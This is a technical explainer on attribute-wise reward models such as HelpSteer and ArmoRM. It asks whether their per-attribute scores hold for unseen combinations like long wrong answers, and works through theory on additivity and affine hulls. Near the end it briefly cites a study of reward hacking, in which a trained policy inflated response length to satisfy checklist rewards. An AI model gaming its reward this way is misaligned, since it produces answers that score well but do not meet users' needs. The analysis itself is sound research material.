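# Testing whether attribute-wise reward scores hold for unfamiliar combinations of attributes

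## What attribute-wise reward scores are and what a correct score means

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for the quality of the response. Developers of language models need such a number because people cannot grade every response that a model produces while it is learning. In the usual procedure, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, human labellers pick the better of two responses to the same prompt and developers fit a reward model to those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$:

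$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would leave the fit just as good, so these scores rank responses to the same prompt but have no fixed unit. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench, a public test that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt.

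A single number also doesn't show why a response did well, such as whether it was accurate or only long. Some developers therefore ask raters to grade named properties of a response, called attributes, separately and train a model to reproduce each grade. A model that returns one score per attribute is an attribute-wise reward model.

### One network, several heads

In the common design, a large language model without its word-predicting layer converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. A small component for each attribute, its head, converts that list into a score. In the simplest case the head is a weighted sum with its own coefficients $v_k$:

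$$s_k(x,y) = v_k^\top f(x,y), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

Training makes the squared difference between $s_k(x,y)$ and the rating $h_k(x,y)$ as small as possible, summed over attributes and averaged over responses. Reinforcement learning still needs one number, so developers weight and add the scores into a combined reward:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset provides a concrete example of these symbols. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023, *HELPSTEER*) had about 200 contractors in the United States rate responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4, and kept 37,120 rated responses.

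| Attribute | What raters judge | Rating of 0 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully in line with the request |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | All wrong, or task not attempted | Accurate, no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | Incomprehensible | Clear throughout |
| Complexity | Sophistication of the language | Anyone can follow it | An expert could have written it |
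| Verbosity | Amount of text, given the prompt | As concise as possible | Lengthy or wordy |

For complexity and verbosity, a rating of 4 is not better than a rating of 0. Verbosity is also relative to the request, so two responses of the same length can earn different ratings if one prompt called for a yes or no and the other for an explanation.

In one worked example for raters, the task is to summarize a paragraph about blue light in two sentences. A response that copied the paragraph's first sentence received 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. A proper summary received 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2, in the same order. An overall grade would hide the fact that the copied sentence is perfectly clear but nearly useless.

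For the successor dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected at least three ratings per response and trained a reward model with a single linear layer and five outputs. They searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, and for their 70-billion-parameter model arrived at

$$R = 0.65\,s_{\text{help}} + 0.8\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{coh}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{compl}} - 0.4\,s_{\text{verb}}$$

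This formula gives 8.45 to the proper summary and 2.75 to the copied sentence when applied to the raters' own grades for the blue-light responses. When the researchers used the same reward model to train a language model, they kept the first three weights and dropped the terms for complexity and verbosity, which changed the reward without changing the heads.

Fixed weights are a crude instrument, since safety matters a great deal for some prompts and hardly at all for a geometry problem. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, lets the weights vary. It has 19 heads, trained on several datasets, some with human ratings and some with ratings by the language model GPT-4. A second, small network reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights $g_k(x)$, none of them negative, which sum to 1. Weights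 of this kind cannot penalise length, so the designers first subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each other score:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(s_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big)$$

They choose each $\lambda_k$ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the correlation only on average over that dataset, so the score may still correlate with verbosity among rare kinds of responses. The weights depend only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights.

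Researchers still often study ArmoRM. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests it among other models, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, uses it as a stress test because its weights change with every prompt. Newer systems use different layouts. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a model for images and text that scores 21 dimensions. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), which concerns the quality of research questions, each head is a separate small network on top of a frozen language model. *LexReward* (2026) trains a separate copy of the whole network for each of three dimensions of legal writing, then merges the copies into one.

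A single overall score is an alternative to this design, and some of NVIDIA's own results support it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on helpfulness ratings alone reached 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.4 for the model with all five attributes, and it needed no weighted sum. For the next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 overall preferences between two responses and no new attribute ratings. The attribute-wise model still has an anchored scale. A correctness score of 4 is supposed to have a meaning of its own, so it can be judged wrong without comparing it to another score.

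### Combinations, and other ways to be unfamiliar

A combination is a set of values, one for each of several attributes, such as incorrect and long. The simplest case has two attributes with two values each. If a response is either correct or incorrect and either short or long, there are four combinations. The examples that Wang and colleagues reproduce from the HelpSteer2 rating guidelines cover three of the four.

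| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "No" in reply to a yes-or-no question (correctness 4, verbosity 0) | A long list of eczema treatments (correctness 3, verbosity 4) |
| **Wrong** | Eczema as the sign of a tainted soul (correctness 0, verbosity 1) | No example |

The full guidelines contain more examples, and a dataset of 21,362 responses very likely includes some long wrong answers, so the gap here is an accident of which examples were selected. But if a developer removed every response that is both wrong and long from the training data, the model would still train on wrong responses, all of them short, and on long responses, all of them right. Wrong-and-long would then be a held-out combination, meaning that it is absent from training although each of its parts occurs there. The developer could then give the model a long, polished, wrong answer and check the correctness score.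 Scoring such answers correctly is compositional generalization. Whether the remaining data even determine the right score is a separate question.

Real datasets are less tidy, but they raise the same concern. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that HelpSteer2 does not represent every combination equally, and that a model could do well on some combinations and worse on others. The merged data used to train ArmoRM include many ratings for verbosity and many for safety, but no response with both. A response from HelpSteer has only HelpSteer's five ratings, a response from the safety dataset BeaverTails has only a safety label, and the training loss skips missing ratings.

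A response can also be unfamiliar because one attribute takes a value outside the training range. Responses averaged 497 characters in the first HelpSteer and 1,493 in HelpSteer2, so a 5,000-character essay would be unfamiliar to a head trained only on the first set, whether or not the essay was accurate. The subject matter can also be new. HelpSteer2 excluded prompts that contained code because its raters lacked the expertise, so a short, correct program would be unfamiliar to heads trained on that set, regardless of its combination of attributes.

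In the literature, "out-of-distribution" can refer to any of these cases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a preference head and attribute heads on one shared network. They found that the attribute ratings made the reward harder to exploit when the prompts came from a different source than the training data. That is encouraging, but the experiment did not control which attributes occurred together. A test of compositional generalization has to keep the subject and each separate attribute value familiar. Otherwise, an incorrect score for a long, wrong answer about Python could be due to the unfamiliar subject rather than the combination of length and wrongness.

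### What a correct score could mean

The most direct standard is agreement with careful human ratings, so $s_k(x,y)$ should be close to $h_k(x,y)$. A weaker standard is correct ordering, where the more accurate of two responses gets the higher correctness score. We can also require that a head's score stay the same when only other attributes change. For example, if a longer version of an answer deserves the same correctness rating as the shorter one, both should get the same correctness score.

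A head that matched the ratings everywhere would give equally rated responses the same score and put unequally rated ones in the right order. Every real head makes some errors, so it can meet one standard while failing another. Four responses to one prompt and three invented correctness heads illustrate this.

| Response | Human rating | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
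| Right, long | 4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, long | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

All three heads score every right answer above every wrong one, so all three would pass a test of order. Head B ignores length, but each of its scores is off by 1.4 points, which would make them useless for setting a quality threshold. Heads A and C have the same average error, 0.5 points. Head A's error comes from a general bonus of 0.8 points for length, which is easy to notice on ordinary responses. Head C is perfect on the three combinations that occur in training and wrong by 2 points on the missing one, so a test on responses that resemble the training data would rate it the best of the three.

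Whether a score agrees with a rating depends on who did the rating. ArmoRM has separate heads for HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's similar "truthfulness" because people rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second, under different instructions. Human raters also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. After filtering, kappa was 0.793 for correctness, 0.548 for verbosity and 0.428 for coherence. Because raters agree less on coherence, a coherence score that differs from one rater's grade is not clearly wrong.

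Rankings can hold information that ratings lack. In Wang and colleagues' data, when raters gave two responses the same helpfulness grade, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. That finding concerns overall preference, but a five-point scale is just as coarse for correctness.

The demand that a head stay still needs the most care, because the attributes are not independent by definition. HelpSteer's correctness includes completeness. If someone shortens an answer and a necessary detail goes missing, the correctness score ought to fall. Helpfulness is a verdict on the whole response and should certainly react when a right answer becomes a wrong one. Verbosity is cleaner, since the HelpSteer2 guidelines state outright that an incorrect answer can still be succinct. So the sensible requirement is that a head's score should move only when a careful rater's grade for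 that attribute would move, which means that testers need the grades as well as the scores. (Raters' grades for different attributes also tend to rise and fall together, and that complicates matters further.)

### Errors in a head and errors in the weights

When the combined reward prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one, the fault may lie in the weights or in the attribute scores. Suppose both heads are accurate, and the short right answer scores 4 for correctness and 0 for verbosity, while the long wrong one scores 1 and 4. With a weight of 0.5 on each attribute, the combined rewards are 2.0 and 2.5, so the wrong answer wins even though every attribute score is accurate. Better weights would fix this, but they would not fix Head C, whose correctness score for the long wrong answer is inaccurate before any weighting.

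The two kinds of error can also cancel. Under the HelpSteer2 weights, Head C's 2 extra points of correctness add 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the combined reward, and a verbosity score of 4 subtracts 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the length penalty would exactly offset the head's error. If the developers then dropped the verbosity term before training a language model, as the HelpSteer2 team did, the long wrong answer would keep its undeserved 1.6 points, and training would reward similar answers.

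Some designs make the two faults easier to separate. In ArmoRM, the heads were trained first, then frozen while the weights were fitted on preference pairs, so the second stage could not change the attribute scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026) follows the same order with two heads, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a final component that learns how to weigh them. In both systems, a tester can read the attribute scores before they are weighted and compare each one with a rating of the same attribute.

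## When training data settle the score of an unseen combination

Suppose raters have graded three kinds of response to a prompt for correctness. They gave long right answers a 4, short right answers a 4, and short wrong answers a 1. (An answer is "right" if its main claim passes a fact check, but the raters' grade also takes completeness into account.) Nobody has graded a long wrong answer, so the developer has to work out its score from the other three.

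An additive rule gives each attribute a fixed contribution. Length made no difference among right answers, so under this rule it makes none among wrong answers, and the long wrong answer gets 1 + (4 − 4) = 1. Another rule starts at 1 and adds 3 points if the answer is right or long. It reproduces the three grades just as well but gives the long wrong answer 4.

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Every rule of the form

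$$f_\lambda(c,\ell) = 1 + 3c + \lambda\,\ell\,(1-c)$$

fits the three grades perfectly, because $\ell(1-c)$ is zero for everything except long wrong answers. The additive rule has $\lambda = 0$ and the "right or long" rule has $\lambda = 3$. Head C in the earlier example, which gave the long wrong answer 3 points instead of 1, has $\lambda = 2$.

More data of the same kind would not help. Sevi and Laulainen (2026) prove this for a general class of problems in *Stable but Hidden*. Their application is materials science, where laboratories may have measured compounds with element A and compounds with element B but none with both. Even if everything except $\lambda$ is known, and $\lambda$ is known to lie between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee an expected squared error below $\Lambda^2$ on our missing combination. If the unknown grade could be anything from 0 to 4, the safest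 guess is 2, and that guess may be off by 2 points no matter how many more answers the raters grade that are short or right but not both.

Agreement between models doesn't show that a score is right either. Five heads trained from different random starting points may all give the long wrong answer a 1 because they all tend towards additive rules. In Sevi and Laulainen's materials data, disagreement among models that had no joint measurements was a poor guide to which pairs of elements would be hard to predict. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly concludes that training loss alone cannot distinguish solutions that generalize to new combinations from those that don't. The missing value has to come from an assumption, and additivity is the one researchers have worked out most fully.

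### Additive energies and the discrete affine hull

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) ask when a classifier can recognise combinations of attributes absent from its training data. Their running example is a set of bird photographs with landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. The mathematics is the same if we replace bird type and background with correctness and length.

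An input $x$ has attributes $z = (z_1,\dots,z_m)$, and each attribute takes one of $d$ values. The central assumption is that inputs follow an additive energy distribution:

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{Z}(z)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\Big)$$

An energy $E_i(x,z_i)$ is a penalty that is small when the input fits the value $z_i$. One energy would be small for texts that contain errors and another for long texts, so a text for which both are small is probable under "wrong and long". The factor $\mathbb{Z}(z)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each energy can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text, but it can depend on only one attribute, so the formula cannot include a penalty specific to the combination "wrong and long". Mahajan and colleagues give an example with text, in which one energy depends on whether an online comment is toxic and another on which demographic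 group it concerns.

We next write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, using one-hot coding for each attribute. Right is (1, 0), wrong is (0, 1), short is (1, 0) and long is (0, 1). Joining the two codes gives a vector $\sigma(z)$, so wrong-and-long becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). If $E(x)$ lists all the energies in the same order, the sum in the exponent is the dot product $\langle \sigma(z), E(x)\rangle$.

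In this coding, we can build the missing combination from the three familiar ones:

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{wrong, short}} - \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{right, short}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{right, long}} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{wrong, long}}$$

The weights are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1. The discrete affine hull of a set of training combinations $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(k)}$ consists of every combination that such a calculation can reach:

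$$\mathrm{DAff} = \Big\{ z : \sigma(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \sigma(z^{(j)}),\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j = 1 \Big\}$$

The same weights work for graded scores. If a score is a sum of one contribution per attribute, $f(z) = \sum_i f_i(z_i)$, then the score of any combination in the hull is the same weighted sum of the training scores. In our example, that sum is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, which matches the result from the additive rule.

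### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 in *Compositional Risk Minimization* concerns the distributions of inputs. Write $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ for the set of training combinations. If the true distribution $p$ and the learned distribution $\hat p$ are both additive energy distributions, then

$$\hat p(\cdot \mid z) = p(\cdot \mid z)\ \text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}} \;\Longrightarrow\; \hat p(\cdot \mid z') = p(\cdot \mid z')\ \text{ for all } z' \in \mathrm{DAff}(\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}})$$

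The proof takes logarithms. Where the two distributions match, their summed energies can differ only by a constant $C(z)$ that does not depend on the input:

$$\langle \sigma(z), \hat E(x)\rangle = \langle \sigma(z), E(x)\rangle + C(z)$$

Multiplying each of these equations by its weight $\alpha_z$ and adding the results gives the same relation for the new combination $z'$, with a new constant. This constant only rescales the whole distribution, and normalising cancels it, so the learned distribution is exact for $z'$ too.

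Theorem 2 extends this to classifiers. An ordinary classifier that predicts whole combinations assigns zero probability to any combination absent from training. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four clouds of points centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If the last cloud is left out of training, the classifier that best fits the training data splits the lower left corner along its diagonal, labelling one half (−1, 1) and the other (1, −1). By analogy, a classifier trained without long wrong answers would label one as either long and right or short and wrong.

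Their remedy is to train an additive energy classifier on the familiar combinations and then change its offsets:

$$\hat q(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(-\langle \sigma(z), \hat E(x)\rangle + \log \hat q(z) - B^\star(z)\big)$$

Here $\hat q(z)$ is an estimate of how common each combination will be at test time, and $B^\star(z)$ is an offset computed from training inputs alone, even for missing combinations. The theorem has four conditions. The inputs must follow additive energy distributions, the test combinations must lie in the hull, the trained classifier must be exactly right on the training distribution, and $\hat q(z)$ must be correct. Then $\hat q(z \mid x)$ equals the true probability for every test combination. (The paper's experiments use image and text classifiers, not reward models.)

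Theorem 3 gives the number of combinations that the training data need. Draw $s$ combinations uniformly at random, with replacement, from all $d^m$. If

$$s \ge 2c\,(md + d\log d)$$

and $d$ is large enough, then with probability greater than $1 - 1/c$ the hull contains all $d^m$ combinations, and the guarantee of Theorem 2 covers them all.

Training data do not settle the score of a combination outside the hull, even if scores are additive. Suppose the data contain only short right answers, graded 4, and long wrong answers, graded 1. If the 3-point gap is due entirely to wrongness, a long right answer deserves 4. If it is due entirely to length, that answer deserves 1. Both explanations are additive and fit the data. Mahajan and colleagues prove the general result for two attributes. If two groups of training combinations share no attribute value, we can add any function to one attribute's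 energies within a group and subtract it from the other attribute's energies. Every sum within the group stays the same, but sums that mix values from the two groups change. For additive scores, linear algebra extends this to any number of attributes. Whenever a combination lies outside the hull, some additive function is zero on all the training combinations and nonzero on that one.

### Five attributes with five grades each

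HelpSteer has five attributes with five grades each, so $m = 5$, $d = 5$, and there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. An additive score has one baseline and four free contributions per attribute, which makes 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 unknowns. The scores of 21 well-chosen combinations, less than 1% of the total, therefore determine the scores of all 3,125. One such set contains the combination graded 2 on every attribute and the 20 combinations that differ from it on exactly one attribute.

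Random sampling needs more draws. The formula in Theorem 3 gives $2c(25 + 5\ln 5) \approx 66c$, or about 661 draws for a 90% guarantee ($c = 10$). However, this formula drops a term that matters when $d$ is as small as five. The bound proved in the appendix, $2cd(m + 1 + \ln d)$, keeps that term and gives about 761 draws. Both figures are cautious because the proof relies on Markov's inequality, a very general bound that usually overestimates.

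A bigger problem for real rating data is that the combinations are not drawn uniformly at random. Attribute grades rise and fall together, so a few combinations account for most of the responses. Others hardly exist, since it is hard to imagine an incomprehensible response that is fully helpful. A dataset of 20,000 responses could therefore fail to meet the hull's requirements, even though 761 uniform draws would very probably meet them.

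### How well reward heads fit the theory

One-hot coding treats grades as unrelated categories and ignores that 3 lies between 2 and 4, so the theory overstates how many combinations a reward head needs. If each attribute affected the score linearly, five attributes would need only 1 + 5 = 6 well-chosen combinations. Linearity is a further assumption, though, and a correctness grade may well drop more sharply between no errors and one error than between five errors and six.

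Inferring a grade from other combinations accumulates the noise in their grades, so a precise estimate can take many ratings. Zhang and colleagues model each label as a hidden true score plus noise, and allow the noise in the overall preference to correlate with the noise in the attribute ratings. Suppose each grade has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The calculation 1 − 4 + 4 combines three noisy grades, so the result has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{3} \approx 0.87$. In the design with 21 combinations, inferring the grade of a response that differs from the baseline on all five attributes requires five grades with weight +1 and the baseline grade with weight −4. This gives a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{5 + 16} \approx 2.3$, more than half of the scale. Averaging 25 ratings per combination would reduce it to about 0.46.

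The attributes of real text also interact. A short wrong answer is often entirely wrong, whereas a long one may contain one false claim among ten true ones. Raters could reasonably give the long answer a 2 for correctness, and the additive prediction of 1 would then be too low. The example also violates the assumption about energies, because how wrongness appears in the text depends on length.

Length raises a further difficulty. The theorems assume that every input has some chance of appearing under every combination of attributes, but an 800-word text has no chance of appearing as a short answer. The training data in our example contain no text that resembles a long wrong answer, so they cannot be used to check what the network computes for one. Theorem 2 requires a classifier that is right for all inputs, which an ordinary training run cannot produce here.

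Linear heads do not solve the problem, because each head is a weighted sum of the network's features, not of the attributes. If one feature in $f(x,y)$ is active only for long wrong answers, the head can give it any weight without changing the training error, and that weight corresponds to $\lambda$. Reward heads also lack the classifier training and the change of offsets that Theorem 2 requires.

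### Which representations favour the additive rule

A head trained in the usual way still has to give the long wrong answer some score. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, work out what that score would be for a linear readout on a fixed network. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many attribute values they share. With two attributes, the trained model has the form

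$$f(z_1,z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

on the training combinations, where the last term lets it fit any grades whatsoever. For an unseen pair, the last term is missing and only $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$ remains. Such a model is therefore additive on new combinations without anyone having designed it to be.

The model's predictions can still be inaccurate, because training spreads the weights over $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_{12}$. Part of what belongs in $f_1$ and $f_2$ ends up in $f_{12}$ and disappears on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one of their examples, the model must add two hidden values between −4 and 4 and trains only on pairs in which at least one value is zero. On new pairs it returns two thirds of the correct sum, so a pair that should give 6 gives 4. Image networks trained on similar tasks also produced compressed predictions,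 and training on a larger share of the combinations reduced the compression.

They also describe a shortcut bias in a task where a context signal determined which of two features set the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training cases, and image networks did worse than chance on the missing combinations. Our three familiar combinations allow a similar shortcut, since "long means right, short means wrong" is correct for two of the three. A head that relies on this shortcut would overrate long wrong answers.

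The theory fits best where developers freeze the language model and train only linear heads. It is less certain where training also changes the network's features, and real text may not have the regular similarities the theory assumes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks structured like a typical attribute-wise reward model. The features became additive only when the training data covered a wide variety of combinations, and adding more images of the same combinations did not help. They also prove that once the features are additive, two combinations per attribute value are enough to generalize to unseen combinations.

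A later paper by the same group asks what features must look like if generalization is to be reliable. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider attributes with two values and linear heads trained with the standard classification loss. They require the heads to be right on every combination, and to give the same probabilities whichever of the permitted sets of combinations they were trained on. For $k$ attributes, one permitted type of set has $1 + k$ combinations: a starting point and one change in each attribute. The features must then be a sum of one vector per attribute value:

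$$f(x_z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,z_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

In other words, changing an answer from right to wrong shifts its features by the same vector whether the answer is short or long, and that vector is at right angles to the shift from short to long. Features with this structure are also sufficient under the same conditions.

Existing image models only partly meet the requirement. After adjustments, sums of this kind explained about 40–60% of the variation in their features, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive features did better on unseen combinations. The proof does not apply directly to most attribute heads, because they train on graded ratings with squared error. A tester could still measure how additive a reward model's features are in the same way, given responses that represent every combination.

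### Other assumptions that could fill the gap

Additivity is not the only assumption that can settle an unseen combination. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, infer interactions from data in which only one factor is active at a time, such as the effects of single drugs. They assume that random variation enters before the nonlinear step that creates the interaction:

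$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big)$$

They also assume that the interaction part either always increases or always decreases as the noise $\varepsilon$ increases. For example, if $Y = \exp(X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon)$, the outcomes for a single drug spread out more as the dose rises. This growing spread reveals the exponential shape, which implies that two drugs multiply each other's effects. For reward heads, this approach would need the full distribution of ratings for each kind of response, and a few grades on a five-point scale give little information about it. There is also no obvious reason why disagreement between raters should enter the ratings in the way the model requires.

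Other work relies on hidden structure. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) break high-level concepts into simpler ones that recur in similar contexts, and prove that this can support more complex relations than addition. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that generalization in language models' reasoning depends on whether training recovers the underlying modules. On this view, the score of a long wrong answer might be predictable if its parts, such as a false claim followed by a sound explanation, had occurred together in other responses. But someone would have to show that the reward model had learned those parts.

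### Finding out which combinations could be inferred

A tester can check whether a missing combination lies in the hull before running the reward model. The tester writes each combination in the training data as a row $\sigma(z)$ of a matrix, then appends the row for the missing combination. If the rank stays the same, the combination lies in the hull and an additive rule determines its score from the training data. If the rank goes up, the training data don't determine the score, even for a perfectly additive head.

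Here is an invented dataset with two attributes, in which better answers are always wordier.

| Correctness | Verbosity 0 | Verbosity 1 | Verbosity 2 | Verbosity 3 | Verbosity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | Present | Present | Present |
| 3 | – | – | Present | Present | Present |
| 2 | Present | Present | – | – | – |
| 1 | Present | Present | – | – | – |
| 0 | Present | Present | – | – | – |

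The training data include every grade of both attributes and 12 of the 25 combinations, but none of the other 13 lies in the hull because the two blocks share no grade. Adding responses with correctness 1 and verbosity 3 would connect the blocks and bring all 25 combinations into the hull, which thousands more responses inside the blocks would not do.

If a head misjudges a combination outside the hull, the training data did not determine its score, and correcting the error requires different data. When the combination is inside the hull, human ratings of it can show whether the attributes interact or the head has failed to learn an additive pattern. The method requires every response to have a grade for each attribute being tested. To apply it to verbosity and safety in ArmoRM's training data, a tester would first need new ratings to supply the missing grades.

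Rating the missing combination directly often takes less work than inferring its score. Sevi and Laulainen show that if the unknown interaction has $r$ parts and testers take $m$ well-chosen joint measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the error scales as $\sigma^2 r / m$. Our long wrong answer has one unknown, $\lambda$. With the same noise as before, 25 ratings of long wrong answers would estimate their average grade with a standard error of 0.1, without assuming additivity. The number of ratings needed grows quickly when many combinations are missing. Allowing every pair of HelpSteer's five attributes to interact would add 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 unknowns to the original 21, so raters would have to grade at least 181 different combinations.

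## What correlations between attribute scores reveal

Five attributes with five grades each allow 3,125 combinations, far more than anyone would rate by hand, so a tester has to choose which ones to check. The easiest way to choose is to score a batch of ordinary responses on every attribute and see which scores rise and fall together. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation $r$, which is 1 when two scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one and 0 when they have no linear relation. If two attributes have a strong positive correlation, few responses are high on one and low on the other, so a head has had little chance to learn those combinations.

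### Which combinations the HelpSteer data leave scarce

Wang and colleagues give each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both of NVIDIA's datasets, based on the human ratings.

| Attribute | $r$ with helpfulness, HelpSteer | $r$ with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean grade, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
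| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same rating. The unrounded figures give the average squared gap between the two grades:

$$1.2689^2 + 1.2703^2 - 2(0.943)(1.2689)(1.2703) + (2.9644 - 2.8655)^2 \approx 0.19$$

A response whose two grades differ by 2 adds 4 to the sum of squared gaps, so at most 0.19/4, or about 5%, of the 21,362 responses can have a gap that large. That is about 1,000 responses, and the true number is probably much lower because smaller gaps also add to the sum. A correct answer that ignores the format the user asked for would be one of these rare cases.

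Long wrong answers are a different matter. The table has no correlation between correctness and verbosity, but three attributes cannot have just any three correlations, and the two known ones limit the third:

$$r_{cv} = r_{ch}\,r_{hv} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{ch}^2)(1-r_{hv}^2)} \quad \text{at the extremes}$$

In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and verbosity lies somewhere between −0.28 and 0.39, so the two cannot be strongly correlated. In the first HelpSteer, it lies between −0.29 and 0.72, so a strong correlation is possible.

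A combination can also be rare because one of its grades is rare. Coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, and its small standard deviation means that at most 6% of responses have a grade of 1 or lower. Incoherent responses are therefore rare, including correct ones, and the correlation of 0.498 doesn't show this. Anyone can check for it by counting the responses for each pair of grades, since NVIDIA released both datasets.

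The correlations also depend on where the responses came from, how people rated them, and the mix of prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop for coherence to stronger language models, which left little variation in coherence to correlate with other attributes. HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per response, up from one in the first HelpSteer. Averaging over more raters reduces the random errors that weaken correlations, which may explain part of the rise from 0.853 to 0.943. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimate that 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer's validation set lies between prompts, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2's. If easy prompts get answers that are both right and clear, the two attributes correlate across the whole dataset even if they vary independently among answers to the same prompt.

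### Why a high correlation is ambiguous

The same calculation works on a reward model's scores. For two linear heads with coefficients $v_a$ and $v_b$, the correlation is

$$r_{ab} = \frac{v_a^\top \Sigma\, v_b}{\sqrt{(v_a^\top \Sigma\, v_a)(v_b^\top \Sigma\, v_b)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the network's features vary together across the scored responses. The same two heads can have a high correlation on one batch of responses and none on another, because a new batch changes $\Sigma$.

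A high correlation between two scores may only mean that the attributes themselves go together. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model was trained with rewards from a checklist, and its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the items that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to meeting items that required something to be absent. The paper doesn't establish causation, but a longer answer has more room for the details on a checklist. HelpSteer's correctness attribute includes completeness, so an accurate correctness head could correlate with length for the same reason.

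The human labels may also correlate attributes that are uncorrelated in the responses themselves, and a head that predicts the labels well would reproduce that correlation. Or the labels may be fine, but the head may have learned to treat length or polish as a sign of accuracy. All three explanations predict a positive correlation.

Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute scores correlated highly with verbosity. They took this as evidence of bias, so they subtracted part of the verbosity score from the others. If the correlation arose partly because longer answers were more complete and deserved higher scores, the subtraction also penalised complete answers.

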